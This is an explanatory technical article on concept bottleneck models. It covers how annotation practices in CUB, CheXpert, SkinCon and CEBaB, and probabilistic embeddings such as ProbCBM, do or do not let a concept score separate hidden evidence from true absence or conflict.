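# Probabilistic and evidential concept models: telling "cannot tell" apart from "absent"

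## What a single concept score says and what it hides

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named, human-readable properties of the input (the concepts), then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. The design is appealing because a person can read the concepts to see what the label is based on. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present name and tested it on two tasks: grading knee osteoarthritis from X-rays using ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and distinguishing 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

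The first half of the model, the concept predictor g, maps an input x to one real number per concept, called a logit, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts each logit to a score between 0 and 1. The second half, the task predictor f, computes the label from the scores (in some versions, from the raw logits), so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). For the birds, f was a single linear layer, which gives each species a weighted sum of the concept values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the standard model in the same way, with one logit per concept and concepts that are independent of each other given the image.

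Training requires a label of 1 or 0 for every concept in every image, as well as the final label. Developers can train the two halves separately, train g first and then f on its outputs, or train both together. The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on the birds. Koh and colleagues report a species error of 24% with separate training and 20% with joint training, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The error on single concepts was only about 3%. The concept labels had no value for "could not see", and every bird of a species got the same labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that these shared labels match image-by-image labels only about 82 to 84% of the time.

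The label depends on the image only through the concepts, so a person can replace a predicted concept with their own value and have the model recompute the label. This is called an intervention. In simulations by Koh and colleagues, correcting two of the ten X-ray findings cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. On the bird photographs, they corrected only the concepts that were visible in the image. They had to use the dataset's notes to tell which ones were visible, because the model's scores did not include that information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that correcting uncertain concepts made most models more accurate when the concept list was good, but could make them less accurate when the list came from an automated procedure.

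*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single number for each concept with a vector. The network computes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector for the concept and adds them with weights p and 1 − p, where p is the concept's predicted probability. If a person corrects p from 0.1 to 1, the result changes from a mixture that is nine-tenths "absent" to the "present" vector alone.

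### Buff legs in four photographs

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) uses the bird concept "leg colour: buff" (a pale yellowish brown) to illustrate what an ordinary score leaves out. The model in the paper represents each concept as a region instead of a number. The region for a bird with buff legs fell near the reference point for "present", and the region for a bird with red legs fell near the one for "absent". The regions for two birds whose legs were out of view fell in between and were noticeably larger.

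The examples from here on are four photographs of birds. The first shows a bird standing on a rock with its red legs in plain view. The second shows a bird in deep grass that hides its legs. The third shows a bird in low evening sun, with one lit leg that looks buff and one shaded leg that looks dull red. The fourth shows a museum specimen lying on its back in a drawer. Its legs are clearly buff to any birdwatcher, but the model was trained only on live birds.

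The training loss determines what score the model should give. If a fraction q of the training images that the network cannot tell apart have the label 1, their average loss at a common score s is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is smallest at s = q. A well-trained score is therefore the share of look-alike training images labelled "buff legs". For the bird in the grass, the look-alikes are other birds without visible legs. If nothing else in the picture offers a hint, that share is the base rate, which is how often the concept is present before considering the evidence in the particular image.

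By Bayes' rule, the odds of buff legs after looking equal the odds before looking, multiplied by how much better the evidence fits buff legs than other legs. If the legs on the rock fit "not buff" fifty times better than "buff", the factor is 1/50. The grass offers no evidence, so its factor is 1. In the evening photograph, the lit leg favours buff by ten to one and the shaded leg counts against it by ten to one, so the factor is again 1.

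| Photograph | Evidence about the legs | Score if half of all birds have buff legs | Score if one bird in twenty does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Strong, against | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Grass | None | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Evening sun | Strong, both ways | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Drawer | Clear to a person, foreign to the model | Anything | Anything |

The grass and evening-sun photographs get the same score whatever the base rate. The rock photograph gets a different score only because the bird in the grass gave no other clue to its leg colour, and real photographs usually do give one. If that bird's plumage is fifty times more common among species without buff legs, its score also drops to 0.02, so legs nobody could see get the same score as legs that were plainly red. Kim and colleagues show this kind of guessing with a deer. Their training labels were the same for every image of a species, so the concept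 predictor learned to associate deer with horns and spots, and its predictions for both were highly uncertain when a picture showed neither.

The last column of the table shows why a low score deserves as much suspicion as a middling one. A score of 0.5 means "unsure" and 0.05 means "no" only for a concept with a base rate near one half. If one bird in twenty has buff legs, a model that has learned nothing from the photograph should output exactly 0.05. Sorting doubtful concepts by entropy, a common measure of how unsettled a probability is, would put the invisible legs near the bottom of the list, because entropy is 1 bit at a score of 0.5 and about 0.29 bits at 0.05. Better calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) does not help either, because 0.05 is already perfectly calibrated if 5% of the birds with hidden legs have buff ones.

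The neighbouring concepts are of limited help. The bird concept list in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) has grey, black and buff legs but no red ones. The bird on the rock gets three low scores because its leg colour is not on the list. The bird in the grass also gets three scores below 0.5, as long as no single colour belongs to more than half of all birds. Rounding the scores to yes or no therefore gives the same three answers for both birds.

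The training data contained nothing resembling the specimen in the drawer, so training did not determine its score. The score depends on how the network extrapolates, and it may well be extreme. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that a trained image classifier got wrong with 83% and 88% certainty, even though both came from its standard test set.

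### Ignorance, conflict and the two usual kinds of uncertainty

Ignorance means having little or no evidence either for or against a concept. The grass photograph is a clear example. The drawer is also an example, at least for the model, because it has not learned to use the evidence in the picture. Conflict means having substantial evidence both for and against, as with the two legs in the evening sun. Bad light can also cause ignorance, as it would in a photograph taken in near darkness. The bird on the rock involves neither, because the evidence is ample and points one way. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* calls ignorance "vacuity" and conflict "dissonance", and shows mathematically that both contribute to the entropy of a single prediction.

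A more common distinction is between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. More data or a better model would remove epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the model learns, because the input or its labelling is ambiguous. The uncertainty about the drawer is epistemic, since a few hundred labelled specimens would probably remove it. The uncertainty about the evening photograph is mostly aleatoric, because competent birdwatchers could still disagree about the bird no matter how many others the model had trained on.

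Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up the second in a dictionary. They also show that a single probability hides this difference. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and treats every bias α between 0 and 1 as equally likely, also gets ∫α dα = 1/2. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of concept scores for text. Their example is the restaurant review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A score of 60% for praise of the service may mean that the model was trained on few hedges like "I suppose", or that the sentence is ambivalent.

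The legs hidden in the grass don't fit neatly under either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. More training data would not reveal them, and even a perfect model would have only the base rate and whatever the plumage suggests, which seems to rule out epistemic uncertainty. But a second photograph, taken a moment later from the other side, would settle the matter, and aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to remain however much is learned.

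Researchers classify such cases differently. *UnGAP* (2026), a paper on finding cracks in images, puts occlusion and poor lighting under aleatoric uncertainty, which it calls irreducible because refining the model cannot remove noise from the image. *JUCAL* (2026) calls uncertainty aleatoric when more examples of the same kind cannot reduce it, but notes that measuring additional features can. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude from a similar case that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only have meaning relative to a fixed set of inputs and models. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* goes further, relaying an argument from engineering that an uncertainty is epistemic as long as someone intends to gather more information and becomes aleatoric when they no longer do.

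Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the two-way split is incomplete. In the proof's example, an unknown bit J decides the label at one location, but all the training data come from another location, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to J. However many training examples there are, the uncertainty about the label at the first location remains one bit. None of it is aleatoric, because knowing J would remove it, and a single observation at the first location is enough to do so. Young calls this uncertainty "mechanism-reducible", meaning that it can be reduced only by changing where the data come from. In the grass photograph, this bird's leg colour corresponds to J, photographs of other birds are the uninformative training data, and a second photograph of this bird is the observation that removes the uncertainty. The parallel is inexact, because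 J is part of the rule that generates the labels, while leg colour is a property of one bird. Still, it seems safest to treat "hidden in this image" as a separate case.

### What a model would have to report

To distinguish these cases, a model needs at least two numbers for each concept, one for the amount of evidence for it and one for the amount against it. The rock then has little evidence for the concept and much against it, the evening sun has much of both, and the grass has little of either. Evidential methods rescale these amounts into three masses that sum to 1. A concept embedding model computes two vectors per concept but still falls short, because a single probability p sets how they are mixed and is the only number the reader gets.

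Two numbers still don't distinguish the grass example from the drawer example, since the model has little usable evidence in both. Separating them takes a further signal that shows whether the evidence is lacking in the picture or in the training. This signal is probably harder to supply, because an image from outside the training set can distort the estimate of visibility as easily as the estimate of colour.

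The difference matters to readers of an explanation because absence is itself evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) showed that image classifiers rely on it. For example, a network can raise its score for "Irish setter" because the snout of a rival breed is missing from the picture. The same happens in a bottleneck model with a linear task predictor. Suppose a red-legged species has a weight of −3 on "buff legs". A concept score of 1 takes three points off that species, while a score of 0.02 takes off only 0.06. The species keeps nearly all its points whether the low score came from the visible red legs of a bird on a rock or from the plumage of a bird whose legs are hidden by grass. An explanation that lists "no buff legs" as a reason for the identification is sound for the bird on the rock, but not for the bird in the grass, because its legs were never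 observed.

It matters at least as much to someone deciding what to check. The rock case needs no checking. A reviewer can settle the drawer case at a glance, and the answer is worth adding to the training data. The evening photograph deserves a second opinion, though that may be just as divided. For the bird in the grass, looking harder at the same picture won't help, but finding another photograph or identifying the bird by other features might. Mukherjee and colleagues propose collecting data where epistemic uncertainty is high, sending cases with high aleatoric uncertainty to human review, and abstaining when both are high. If occlusion counts as aleatoric, as in *UnGAP*, this rule sends the bird in the grass to human review, even though a reviewer can't see its legs either.

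## How training labels record concepts that could not be judged

A concept predictor learns what to output from its training labels. If a photograph with hidden legs has the same label as one with visible red legs, ordinary training doesn't teach the model to treat them differently. Dataset builders often ask annotators whether they could see or judge a concept, but the answers tend to be discarded before training.

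### From certainty codes to one answer per species

Koh and colleagues used bird photographs from a dataset called CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They collected its 11,788 photographs from the photo site Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 28 questions about each bird, such as what colour its belly is. That question has 15 possible answers. Treating each possible answer to the 28 questions as a separate yes-or-no attribute gives 312 attributes.

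For each attribute of each image, the dataset's file has a 0 or 1 for presence and, in a separate field, a code for how certain the worker was, according to the dataset's documentation (reposted by shiyegao in *cub200*). The codes are 1 for "not visible", 2 for "guessing", 3 for "probably" and 4 for "definitely", according to PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, a program that loads the data for training. The presence field has no third value, so when a worker could not see the legs, the file still has a 0 or 1 for "buff legs", and only the certainty code shows that the legs were not visible.

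A careful worker would choose "definitely" for the bird on the rock, "not visible" for the bird in the grass, and "guessing" or "probably" for the bird in the evening sun. The specimen in the drawer would also get "definitely", because it is strange only to the model. The raw data therefore distinguish legs that are hidden from legs that are not buff. Conflict is harder to identify from the data, since a worker might choose "guessing" after seeing too little or after seeing two things that disagree.

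Most later work uses a version of CUB that Koh and colleagues prepared. They considered the individual answers too noisy, because each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly "red" where another would call it "rufous". They therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. They did not use the visibility information in training.

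Most species in CUB have about 60 photographs. Suppose that a species has buff legs, which are visible in 40 of its photographs and hidden in the other 20. The vote is "buff", so all 60 photographs get a 1. The loss then penalises the model for predicting less than 1 on the 20 photographs with hidden legs, and the surest way to reduce it is to recognise the species by its plumage and output that species' leg colour. For a red-legged species, the same procedure gives every photograph with hidden legs a 0 for "buff". Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation fails for some birds because of occlusion and differences between sexes and ages.

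The paper is inconsistent about how interventions treat hidden parts. The main text describes correcting only visible concepts, but the appendix describes correcting hidden concepts to 0, whatever the species label. If the appendix is right, hidden buff legs count as present in training and as absent when a simulated person corrects the model.

### Why dropping doubtful answers barely helps

Keeping only the answers that workers were sure of does little to repair the labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* repeated its comparison of the workers' answers with the species labels at each level of certainty. Keeping only "definitely" answers discarded about 45% of the data but raised the match only from about 82% to about 84%.

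Hidden parts therefore cannot be the main cause of the mismatch, because removing every "not visible" answer would then have raised agreement much more than it did. In 64 to 65% of the disagreements in the audit, the worker saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent. Roughly 12% of all answers were of this kind, while in about 6% the species label marks an attribute as present and the worker did not.

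The audit gives three reasons for the mismatch. The vote erases real variation within a species, such as differences in plumage between males and females. Some attributes are out of view or too small to make out. Workers also make mistakes, such as describing a bird's body and tail when only its head is in the picture. Tail attributes and fine details of shape are often not visible, and they match the species labels less well than overall colour and size do.

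The mismatch also means that a model can have high concept accuracy without reporting what the photograph shows. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would score about 82% against the species labels. In the audit, a standard concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model both scored about 95%. They can only score that high by predicting what is typical of the species, even where the photograph doesn't show it. Each species has its own distinct list of labels, so a model that recognises the species can predict all 112 labels from that alone. *SUB* (2025) gives the example of a synthetic picture of a bird that resembles a blue jay but has a yellow crown. The model output exactly the labels for a blue jay, including a blue crown.

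The audit's test with blurred body parts comes closest to the case of the bird in the grass. Blurring the part that a concept refers to lowered the concept embedding model's score for that concept by only 0.034 on average, so a person reading the scores would hardly notice that the evidence was gone. Blurring a random area lowered the score by about half as much.

Training on the workers' answers for each image reduces this problem but does not solve it. In the audit, researchers tested this with a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image, so they could see which patch it used. They gave "not visible" answers a tenth of the weight of "definitely" answers. With species labels, the patch for a body concept was near the correct body part only 18% of the time, because the model often used the head instead. With image-level labels, this rose to 46%. For leg concepts,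 it was still only 4%.

Image-level labels also lowered species accuracy, from 73% to 58% for the standard model and from 77% to 68% for the concept embedding model. Some of the lost accuracy was probably never based on visible concepts. A classifier given only the workers' answers for each photograph named the right species just 37.5% of the time.

Giving "not visible" answers less weight makes the model less confident about hidden parts, but it doesn't add a third answer for "cannot tell". Converting the codes to probabilities has the same limitation. The default settings in PyTorch Concepts assign 0.5 to both "not visible" and "guessing", so a leg the annotator couldn't see and one they guessed about get the same value.

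### Medical findings that nobody assessed or mentioned

In medical data, a missing judgement usually becomes a "no". The knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used come from a long-running study of osteoarthritis. Except for joint space narrowing, the study's radiologists assessed individual findings only in participants who at some point had at least one knee at grade 2 or higher on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and set these other findings to zero for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist found none or that nobody looked.

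This is a reasonable guess for people who never showed clear signs of the disease, but it meant the findings could no longer distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees. Koh and colleagues therefore merged the two grades.

CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, keeps more of the original information. Its labels come from software that searches radiologists' written reports for 14 findings. A finding can be positive, negative, uncertain (as in "possible pneumonia") or unknown, meaning the report does not mention it. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, note that an "uncertain" label does not show whether the radiologist was unsure or the software had trouble with the wording.

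Developers can leave uncertain labels out of the loss, but this also removes many of the borderline cases that a model most needs to learn from. They can count them all as absent, which trains the model to give low scores to suspicious shadows, or all as present, which has the opposite effect. They can also make "uncertain" a separate class, which trains the model to predict when a radiologist would express uncertainty, or replace each uncertain label with a number between 0 and 1.

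Collins and colleagues varied the number used for uncertain labels in models that predicted whether an X-ray was free of findings. Changing it in training made little difference, which they attributed partly to only 5% of the labels being uncertain. The value used during interventions mattered much more. A value of 0 made uncertain findings indistinguishable from negative ones, and interventions helped less than with a value above 0. Because so few labels were uncertain, the experiment is only weak evidence that the training value matters little in other datasets.

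Collins and colleagues, who were studying uncertainty, set uncertain findings to 0.5 and unknown ones to 0 in their simulations on the same X-rays. This treats a finding that the report doesn't mention as absent. That assumption is often fair for a fracture, because a radiologist who saw one would normally report it. It is less safe for minor findings that have little to do with the reason for the X-ray.

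### Redness that annotators may not have seen

Certainty codes don't help if annotators don't realise they have missed something. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in SkinCon, a dataset of skin photographs with yes-or-no labels for 48 clinical concepts. One of these is erythema, or redness of the skin, which is harder to see on dark skin, where pigment can mask it and it often looks violet.

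The comparison was between photographs of light and dark skin with the same disease, so a different mix of diseases could not explain the result. The odds of an erythema label were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. At that ratio, if half of the light-skin photographs of a disease have the label, about 15% of the dark-skin photographs would have it. The odds of a label for unusually dark patches were 6.2 times as high on dark skin as on light skin, and the odds of one for unusually pale patches were 4.5 times as high. Labels for papules (small bumps) and scale, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

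These figures do not prove that annotators overlooked redness. Li and colleagues tested this against captions that dermatologists had checked. If annotators had missed redness mainly on dark skin, then among photographs without an erythema label, the captions should mention redness more often for dark skin than for light. The odds ratio was 0.93, but with only 109 photographs its 95% interval ran from 0.16 to 1.81, too wide to confirm or rule out that pattern. The dermatologists had also seen only the same photographs as the annotators, so they could have missed the same signs. The difference in pigment labels may be partly real, because inflammation more often leaves pigment changes on darker skin.

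Whatever the cause, a concept model that Li and colleagues trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new photographs, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema (redness). It never received the patients' skin type, so it must have learned the pattern from the images. The model's low score for redness on dark skin may therefore mean only that annotators seldom recorded redness in similar pictures. A later section examines whether the model's uncertainty can reveal such errors.

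### What "unknown" means in restaurant reviews

CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, does have a third value, "unknown", but the name is easy to misread. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid workers to rewrite them so that one aspect of the meal changed and everything else stayed the same, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Other workers, five for each judgement, then rated the food, service, ambiance and noise in these texts as "positive", "negative" or "can't tell". The dataset records "can't tell" as "unknown".

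The paper defines "unknown" as an aspect whose value the text does not express, although "can't tell" could suggest that the annotator was undecided. In its example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", the noise level is unknown because the reviewer never mentions it. Many other aspects are unknown because a worker removed the relevant words on request. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), which reuses the dataset, lists the unknown value as "n/a".

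A text gets a label for an aspect if at least three of the five workers chose it, and "no majority" otherwise, which keeps disagreement separate from "unknown". The published counts add up to 17,486 "unknown" labels out of 46,653 (37%) and only 667 cases without a majority (1.4%). "Unknown" makes up 62% of the labels for noise and 19% of those for food, as one would expect if it mostly means that the diner didn't mention the aspect.

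Mukherjee and colleagues report a higher share of unknown labels, 52.2%. Missing labels may explain the difference. Labeling each of the 15,089 texts for four aspects would give 60,356 labels, about 13,700 more than the published counts include. Counting the missing labels as unknown would raise the share from 37% to 51.7%.

The meaning of the "unknown" labels matters more than their exact share, because Mukherjee and colleagues use them as the ground truth for ambiguity when testing a model described in a later section. Most of these labels reflect a lack of evidence, as when a review never mentions noise. A few hide disagreement among the workers. For "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", three workers answered "can't tell" about the ambiance, one answered "positive" and one "negative", so the majority label is "unknown".

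Clear cases of conflict are also missing from test data. Abraham and colleagues put every group of related texts that contained a "no majority" label into the training set, so that the correct answers in the test set would be unambiguous. The test set can still contain three-to-two votes, but no votes more divided than that.

Counting "unknown" as "negative" would be a mistake, because readers treated silence about the food as something between praise and complaint. When workers removed a complaint about the food, the review's overall rating rose by 1.37 stars on average, and when they removed praise, it fell by 1.02 stars.

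### Asking people for degrees of confidence

Another approach is to record each annotator's confidence on a finer scale. Collins and colleagues first tried to do this with CUB's existing codes. They had to choose a probability to represent "probably", and the choice sometimes greatly changed the model's accuracy after an intervention. They also had to decide which answers a worker's doubt applied to. A worker may be sure that a beak is not rounded but hesitate between "dagger" and "pointed". Spreading the doubt over every shape could make interventions much less useful than limiting it to the plausible ones.

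They then collected new answers, which they released as CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through the survey platform Prolific and asked each person all 28 questions about each of two photographs, which produced 4,984 answers. For every question, participants picked the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar for each one to a value between 0 and 100. About half of the photographs were ones that trained models had misidentified.

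The answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. The cluster at 50 is probably an artefact, because the bars started there. Participants also tended to set high probabilities too high and low ones too low, compared with the average of the original CUB answers for the species. This comparison somewhat overstates their errors, since a participant who correctly describes an unusual bird will also differ from the average.

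Models trained on plain yes-or-no labels performed poorly when people intervened with graded answers. Training on softened labels partly helped, but on CUB-S, some human answers still turned a correct identification into a wrong one. In a simulation with handwritten digits, moderate uncertainty in the training labels made models more robust, but too much was harmful.

On the original CUB data, softened labels worked better when Collins and colleagues averaged them over a whole species than when they used individual workers' answers. This is weaker support for graded labels than it seems, because a species average, like the majority vote, also carries information about the bird's species.

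The bars have no setting for "I can't see it". In one example from the study, the bird's back is out of view, so the participant has to spread the probability over several colours. Someone who saw one buff leg and one red leg in the evening sun might set the bars similarly. The graded answers therefore record doubt but don't show whether it comes from missing or conflicting evidence. CUB's original "not visible" code is more informative for the bird in the grass.

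## Probabilistic embeddings: representing each concept as a region

Species-level labels do not show whether a part is hidden in a particular image, so a model trained on them must get any sign of this from another source. Kim and colleagues represent each concept as a region in their Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Model (ProbCBM) and look for that sign in the region's size.

The idea comes from image matching. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for an image, so that similar images end up close together. In *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (2018), Oh, Murphy and colleagues replaced the single point for each image with a probability distribution. They trained their network on pairs of handwritten digits and covered a fifth of the digits partly or completely. If the left digit could be a 1 or a 4 and the right one was clearly a 7, the distribution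 could cover the areas for both 17 and 47. Images with covered digits generally got larger regions than clean ones. In one setting, switching from points to regions raised identification accuracy on images with covered digits from 58% to 76%.

### From a region to a concept score

ProbCBM starts with a standard image network and adds a small module for each concept. For "buff legs", the module outputs 16 means and 16 variances, which define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud in a 16-dimensional space. The space also has two trainable reference points called anchors, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". The probability that the concept is present at any point z is

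p(present | z) = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)),

where ‖z − z⁻‖ is the distance from z to the "absent" anchor and a is a positive number that the model learns, starting from 5. A point equally far from both anchors has a probability of 0.5. The model draws 50 points from the cloud and averages their probabilities to get the concept score. The uncertainty is a separate number, the geometric mean of the 16 variances (the sixteenth root of their product), which measures the volume of the cloud.

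The second anchor lets the model tell absence from uncertainty. Kim and colleagues explain that with only a "present" anchor, the model would learn to put absent concepts anywhere far from it, and their clouds would become much larger than those of present concepts. A large cloud could then mean that the concept is absent. With two anchors, a clearly absent concept has a small cloud near z⁻, while a hidden one can have a large cloud between the anchors.

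The task predictor takes one sampled point per concept, joins the points into one vector and maps it through a linear layer into a second space, where each species has its own anchor. The closer the result is to a species' anchor, the higher its predicted probability. Kim and colleagues trained the concept predictor first, then the task predictor on its outputs. During the second stage, they replaced each sampled point with the correct anchor half the time so that the task predictor would not learn from wrong concepts.

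A one-dimensional example shows how two photographs can have the same score but different uncertainties. Suppose the anchors are at −1 and +1, and a = 5. Between the anchors, the difference in distances is 2z, so the probability at z is σ(10z).

| Photograph | Centre of cloud | Standard deviation | Concept score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red legs in plain view | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
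| Visible legs, colour on the border of buff | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| Hidden legs, no other clue | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Visible legs, colour probably not buff | −0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| Hidden legs, plumage suggests not buff | −0.89 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

For the borderline colour, typical samples at −0.04 and 0.04 have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. For the hidden legs with no other clue, samples at −0.4 and 0.4 have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98. Both pairs average 0.50, but the second cloud has a hundred times the variance of the first.

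The last two rows show the same thing at a low score, where an ordinary model's output looks like a confident "no". The cloud for the hidden legs is centred closer to the "absent" anchor than the cloud for the visible ones, because it is wider and has to be further from the halfway point to keep its average at 0.02. The centre alone would therefore be misleading.

### What determines the size of a region

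The training loss for each concept has two parts. The first is the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, applied to the averaged score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the cloud differs from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. For a dimension with mean m and variance v, it equals

½(v + m² − 1 − ln v).

This term grows without limit as v approaches zero, which stops the network from shrinking every cloud to a point. Its weight in the total loss is only 0.00005.

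Together, the two parts can make the variance follow the ambiguity of the labels. If the legs are clearly red, a wide cloud would put some samples on the "present" side and raise the loss, so the cloud has to stay narrow. If half of the look-alike training images have the label "buff", the best average score is 0.5. A wide cloud centred between the anchors achieves this as well as a narrow one, so the KL term can widen the cloud without raising that loss.

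The same reasoning suggests that the variance of a perfectly trained ProbCBM would add no information beyond the score, which is a serious limit. The first part of the loss depends on the cloud only through the average score, and the second does not depend on the image. The best cloud for an image therefore depends only on q, the share of look-alike training images labeled "present". If two images have the same q for a concept, the loss does not favor giving them different variances, so a perfectly trained ProbCBM would not produce the contrasts in the table.

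Real networks do not reach this ideal, and with such a small KL weight, the loss controls the variance only loosely. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which ProbCBM scores that round to 0.00 have uncertainties ranging from 0 to 1 on a rescaled measure. The examples cover different concepts, so they do not directly test the argument, but they show that a trained model's variance is not determined by its score alone. Any extra information in the variance comes from how the network happens to generalise, and the loss does not ensure that this information concerns visibility.

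The argument also applies to distinguishing ignorance from conflict. The bird in the grass and the bird in the evening sun can both have a q of 0.5, and the loss then favours the same wide cloud for both. Oh and colleagues also tested a mixture of two Gaussians, which could in principle represent conflict as one cloud near each anchor. ProbCBM cannot do this because it has only one Gaussian per concept.

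Species-level labels make hidden parts even harder to detect. If the network can recognise a buff-legged species from its plumage, q is close to 1 even when the legs are hidden, and the best cloud is small and lies near the "present" anchor. The two large clouds that Kim and colleagues show for birds with invisible legs must therefore come from uncertainty about the species or from imperfect learning. A network that recognises species better could be less uncertain about hidden legs.

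ProbCBM summarises the variances by their geometric mean, which can also hide a change in uncertainty. The mean gives all 16 dimensions equal weight, although movement along the line between the anchors affects the score most. If that line runs along one dimension and only the variance there becomes 25 times larger, the reported uncertainty rises by just 22%. Oh and colleagues used the probability that two samples from the same image's distribution would fail to match, a measure more closely tied to the answer.

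### Digits with and without a rival

Kim and colleagues first tested ProbCBM on artificial images of coloured handwritten digits, with each of the ten digits as a concept. The digits form five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). The two digits in a pair share a colour and never appear in the same image. Each image starts with four digits from different pairs, and their combination determines which of 12 classes the image belongs to. The researchers then removed one digit from about half the images.

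For the concept "1", their example image with a 1 had low uncertainty, and so did an image with a 0, because a 0 rules out a 1. An image with neither digit had high uncertainty. The difference between the last two images resembles that between the bird on the rock, whose visible red legs rule out buff ones, and the bird in the grass, whose leg colour is unknown.

The third result is surprising, because a perfect predictor could have been certain there too. Kim and colleagues describe the concept labels as specific to each image, which suggests that an image without a 1 is labeled "absent" for that digit. Even if a removed digit were still labeled "present", a predictor could infer it from the other three, since no two classes have three digits in common. The high uncertainty therefore probably comes from the lack of direct evidence in the image rather than from ambiguous labels. This is encouraging,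 but the result comes from a very small network and simple pictures.

When the researchers covered the top half of a digit, the uncertainty about that digit also rose sharply in their examples.

### Covering part of a photograph

The main test on real photographs used CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The researchers kept 45 of AwA2's 85 attributes and dropped those that a photograph cannot show, such as "fast". They placed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels over the centre of each test image and counted how often the model's uncertainty increased. The patch covered about 4.6% of each CUB bird photograph, which measured 299 by 299 pixels.

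They compared ProbCBM with an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model and an ordinary model with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off each time and combines the answers. For these three models, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. ProbCBM's uncertainty increased in a larger share of images than any other model's, for both concepts and species. MC dropout improved on the ordinary model but did not match ProbCBM.

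This shows that the variance responds to lost information, but the comparison with entropy is not quite fair. Hiding a part should move a well-trained model's score towards the base rate. For a rare concept, that can lower the entropy (by about two-thirds if the score falls from 0.30 to 0.05), even though the model now has less evidence. The researchers also compared ProbCBM's variance with the entropy of other models' scores rather than its own, so the test doesn't show how much information the variance adds to ProbCBM's own scores.

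The test also doesn't check whether uncertainty rises for the right concepts. A patch over a bird's wing should make the model less certain about the wing colour but roughly as certain as before about visible legs. If every increase in uncertainty counted as a success, a model that became less certain about everything would pass. Penaloza and colleagues later found that ProbCBM's uncertainty barely responded to random patches. A later section examines this disagreement.

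Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the patch and shifted the colours of the photographs. On average, larger changes increased uncertainty more. When they sorted the test images into ten equal groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had lower concept and species accuracy. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first improved species accuracy faster than correcting concepts in random order.

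### The effect on accuracy

ProbCBM estimates uncertainty with no obvious loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The CUB figures below are for images of 299 by 299 pixels.

| Model | CUB concepts | CUB species | AwA2 concepts | AwA2 animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.956 | 0.708 | 0.975 | 0.877 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.954 | 0.759 | not reported | not reported |
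| ProbCBM | 0.956 | 0.718 | 0.975 | 0.880 |

The regions contribute little to ProbCBM's small advantage over the ordinary model. On smaller CUB images, species accuracy was 0.670 for the ordinary model, 0.677 for a version of ProbCBM that uses points instead of regions, and 0.680 for the full ProbCBM. The standard deviations were about 0.004 over three runs, so the two ProbCBM results are too close to tell apart. On AwA2, the two versions of ProbCBM had the same accuracy.

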